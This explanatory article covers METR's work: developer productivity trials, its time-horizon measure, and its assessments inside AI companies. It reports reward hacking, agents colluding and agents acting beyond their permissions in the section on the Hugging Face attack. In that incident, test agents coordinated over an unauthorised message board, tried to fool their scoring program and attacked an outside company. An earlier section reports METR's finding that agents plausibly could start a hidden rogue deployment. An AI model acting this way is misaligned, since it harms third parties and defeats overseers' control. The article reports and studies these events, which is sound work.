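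The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result covers a small group using the tools of early 2025, but it gives reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

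METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers relied on agents that could carry out whole tasks, and some refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

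The trial was therefore losing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Timing became unreliable too, because developers often did something else while an agent worked, or ran several agents at once.

On 24 February 2026 METR published the results and said that it was changing the design. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its figures are likely a lower bound because of the selection problems, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*,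 found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks. Its author chose assumptions that favoured high values, to see how much of the speed-up selection might have hidden.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It could also set everyone the same tasks, but these would be less realistic than the tasks developers bring themselves. Assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or none would stop them from holding back particular tasks. However, people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

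### Why both results can hold

The first trial and the time horizon measure different things. In the trial a person worked with the model, so the measured time included writing instructions, waiting and checking. In an invented example, these steps take 30 minutes on a task that the developer could do alone in an hour, and the model's work is usable three times in ten. The other seven times, the developer still has to do the task. The average time is 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 minutes, 20% longer than working alone. If the model's work becomes usable seven times in ten, the average falls to 48 minutes, 20% less than working alone. A model can therefore do a substantial share of tasks by itself and still slow its user down, and better models can reverse the effect.

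The developers in the trial had several reasons to find the model's work unusable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, so it would have failed about half or more of the tasks that took an hour or two, even under METR's clean test conditions. METR measured that horizon against contractors who were new to the code, while the developers knew their own projects. Their code also had to meet the projects' standards for readability, documentation and tests. In separate work, METR found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

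### Objections to the time horizon

METR has few human timings for its longest tasks, where they matter most. In the January 2026 suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

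This supports METR's usual reply, that the rate of progress is more reliable than any one model's horizon. Because the tasks differ so much in length, even large timing errors have little effect on the long-run slope. The reply is less convincing for the recent acceleration. METR's Tom Cunningham points out that if its staff consistently misjudge how long the longest tasks take, they could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The doubling time might also change if stronger contractors had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The choice of tasks matters too, since the January revision alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, so the 3.6-month figure is less reliable than the older seven-month one.

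The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR applied the same method in other fields and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about 2 minutes. Even within software, time may not always be a good guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. The January note leaves this unexplained.

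The limited realism of METR's tasks is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to predict the effect on jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and don't require consulting a colleague. METR reported in its first paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. In its January note, it conceded that the problem is hard to fix, because companies can train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade. To avoid overstating real ability, METR would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the companies do.

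Evidence from workplaces suggests that AI agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's suite gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours at roughly the same success rate. If OpenAI's staff were using a comparable model, its horizon on their work was a tenth of that or less.

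The investor and author Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with other people's extrapolations of METR's chart. He puts the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine and six hours. They used a general index of AI capability to estimate horizons that METR had not measured, which may explain some of the error.

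If real work were harder by a constant factor, METR's trend would still give the right pace of progress. OpenAI's agents have improved at real work, with success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. But Naam calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months of data from one company is not conclusive, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time will overstate how fast AI is improving at the work people give it.

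## METR's assessments inside AI companies

METR measures time horizons for models it can test from outside. Companies also use unreleased models internally, and METR argued in January 2025 that such models can be dangerous before the public sees them. Studying that danger requires a third-party assessment, in which an outside body examines a company's models or practices and publishes its own conclusions. In return for access, the company usually gets the right to redact non-public information before publication.

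### Agents at four companies

In its first large assessment, METR examined whether AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covered 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. They also provided non-public information, such as how their staff used the models.

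METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Keeping one going after people started looking for it, or doing serious damage with it, would be much harder.

METR wrote a private report for each company, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a Backlist page that collects METR's posts. Each company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish. METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company removed anything important to the conclusions. The published report covers only companies that agreed to take part, and its evidence was two months old when it came out.

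### The attack on Hugging Face

Seven weeks later, agents at OpenAI did act together without permission. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

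METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the attack to flaws in the test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

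Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. These were far too long to read in full, so the team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

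OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore report on what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not on how well OpenAI handled the incident.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the report.

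### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic gave METR much more time, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time people worked on the study and held around fifteen interviews. They also reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

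The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many standard tests into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version. In the main published measurement, METR found that Anthropic's index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 – October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
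| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval covers statistical uncertainty under one method of analysis. The range in the second row is wider because it varies the method, and its low end shows hardly any acceleration. The calculation also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. If points have become easier to gain as models improve, a steeper line overstates the change.

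The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with the Mythos model.

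METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate of the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then be a poor guide to real ability, and the lower figure would be weaker evidence about Anthropic.

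Most of the METR staff who did the work shared the overall judgment of about twofold. They based it on everything they had seen, including evidence they could not publish, and METR calls it highly uncertain. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. In its own tests in November, METR found models weaker at work that calls for judgment, which is common in research.

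Faster progress might have causes other than AI, such as a company buying more computing power or hiring more researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That figure is not based on an experiment, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. If it is right, the pace of progress has doubled, and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

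The result seems to have surprised people close to METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is some evidence against the suspicion that METR's expectations biased the result.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because competitors could use a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. It also means that evidence is more likely to be redacted if it explains more about the acceleration.

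The material METR saw included measurements from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and from reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so the full version might not settle the matter.

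The gap is most serious for predictions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can't check whether METR overlooked one. They can at least dispute the estimate of 1.9, because METR published it with its interval and the results of other methods.

### Disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

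METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

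METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at answering such questions, as its 2025 trial with programmers had shown. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it, which METR went on to study that autumn.

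METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published a second review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

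Access to a private version mattered more in the next round. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used that version's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

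METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who had read the assessment and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

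### The dispute over independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's staff whenever it likes.

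Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares its Constellation premises with some of them. Gyges praises the disclosure but thinks it understates the problem, because METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Those rules normally treat an accountant as having a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated someone at the audited firm.

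The financial argument is less direct. Gyges points out that the free model use METR accepts is the main thing AI companies sell. METR used roughly $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation alone. Gyges also looks at where METR's donors get their money. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. Even if this is true, it would show a shared circle of donors, not that Anthropic had any say over METR's findings.

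METR's small size is a simpler problem. Gyges contrasts its staff of about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, with the thousands of people at Anthropic. The November assessment took a little over half a person-year of work, which was enough to study one question in depth but far too little to oversee a whole company.

Anthropic answered part of the criticism about access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The update also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools as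 Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but a company can still withhold much of the evidence without one. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for METR's conclusions from the published acceleration assessment, which was almost finished at the time of the announcement.

METR's main protection is its right to tell readers about redactions. Under the approach to risk assessment that it published on 14 October, it may disclose whether a company has removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This makes it harder for a company to mislead readers by cutting inconvenient evidence, but readers still do not see that evidence. Some of METR's work is also less independent than the rest. METR (2026) states at the top of the page for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that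 it drafted a summary for Anthropic's own documentation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are METR's strongest evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, had argued from inadequate evidence and might have crossed its own warning threshold. Each time, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low. Finding that a model was too dangerous to use would be a harder test of METR's independence, because Anthropic could lose a great deal of money and METR could lose its access.

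METR acknowledges feeling some of this pressure. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, it wrote that it relies on strong relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. These considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, and readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

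Some of the doubts about METR's new role come from its own staff. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued that it was premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Accountants check a company's books against established standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because a field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Six weeks later, in its Anthropic assessment, METR asked readers to rely on its judgment in this way.

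Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said legislators should ask for the full report. Unlike METR's access, a subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill.
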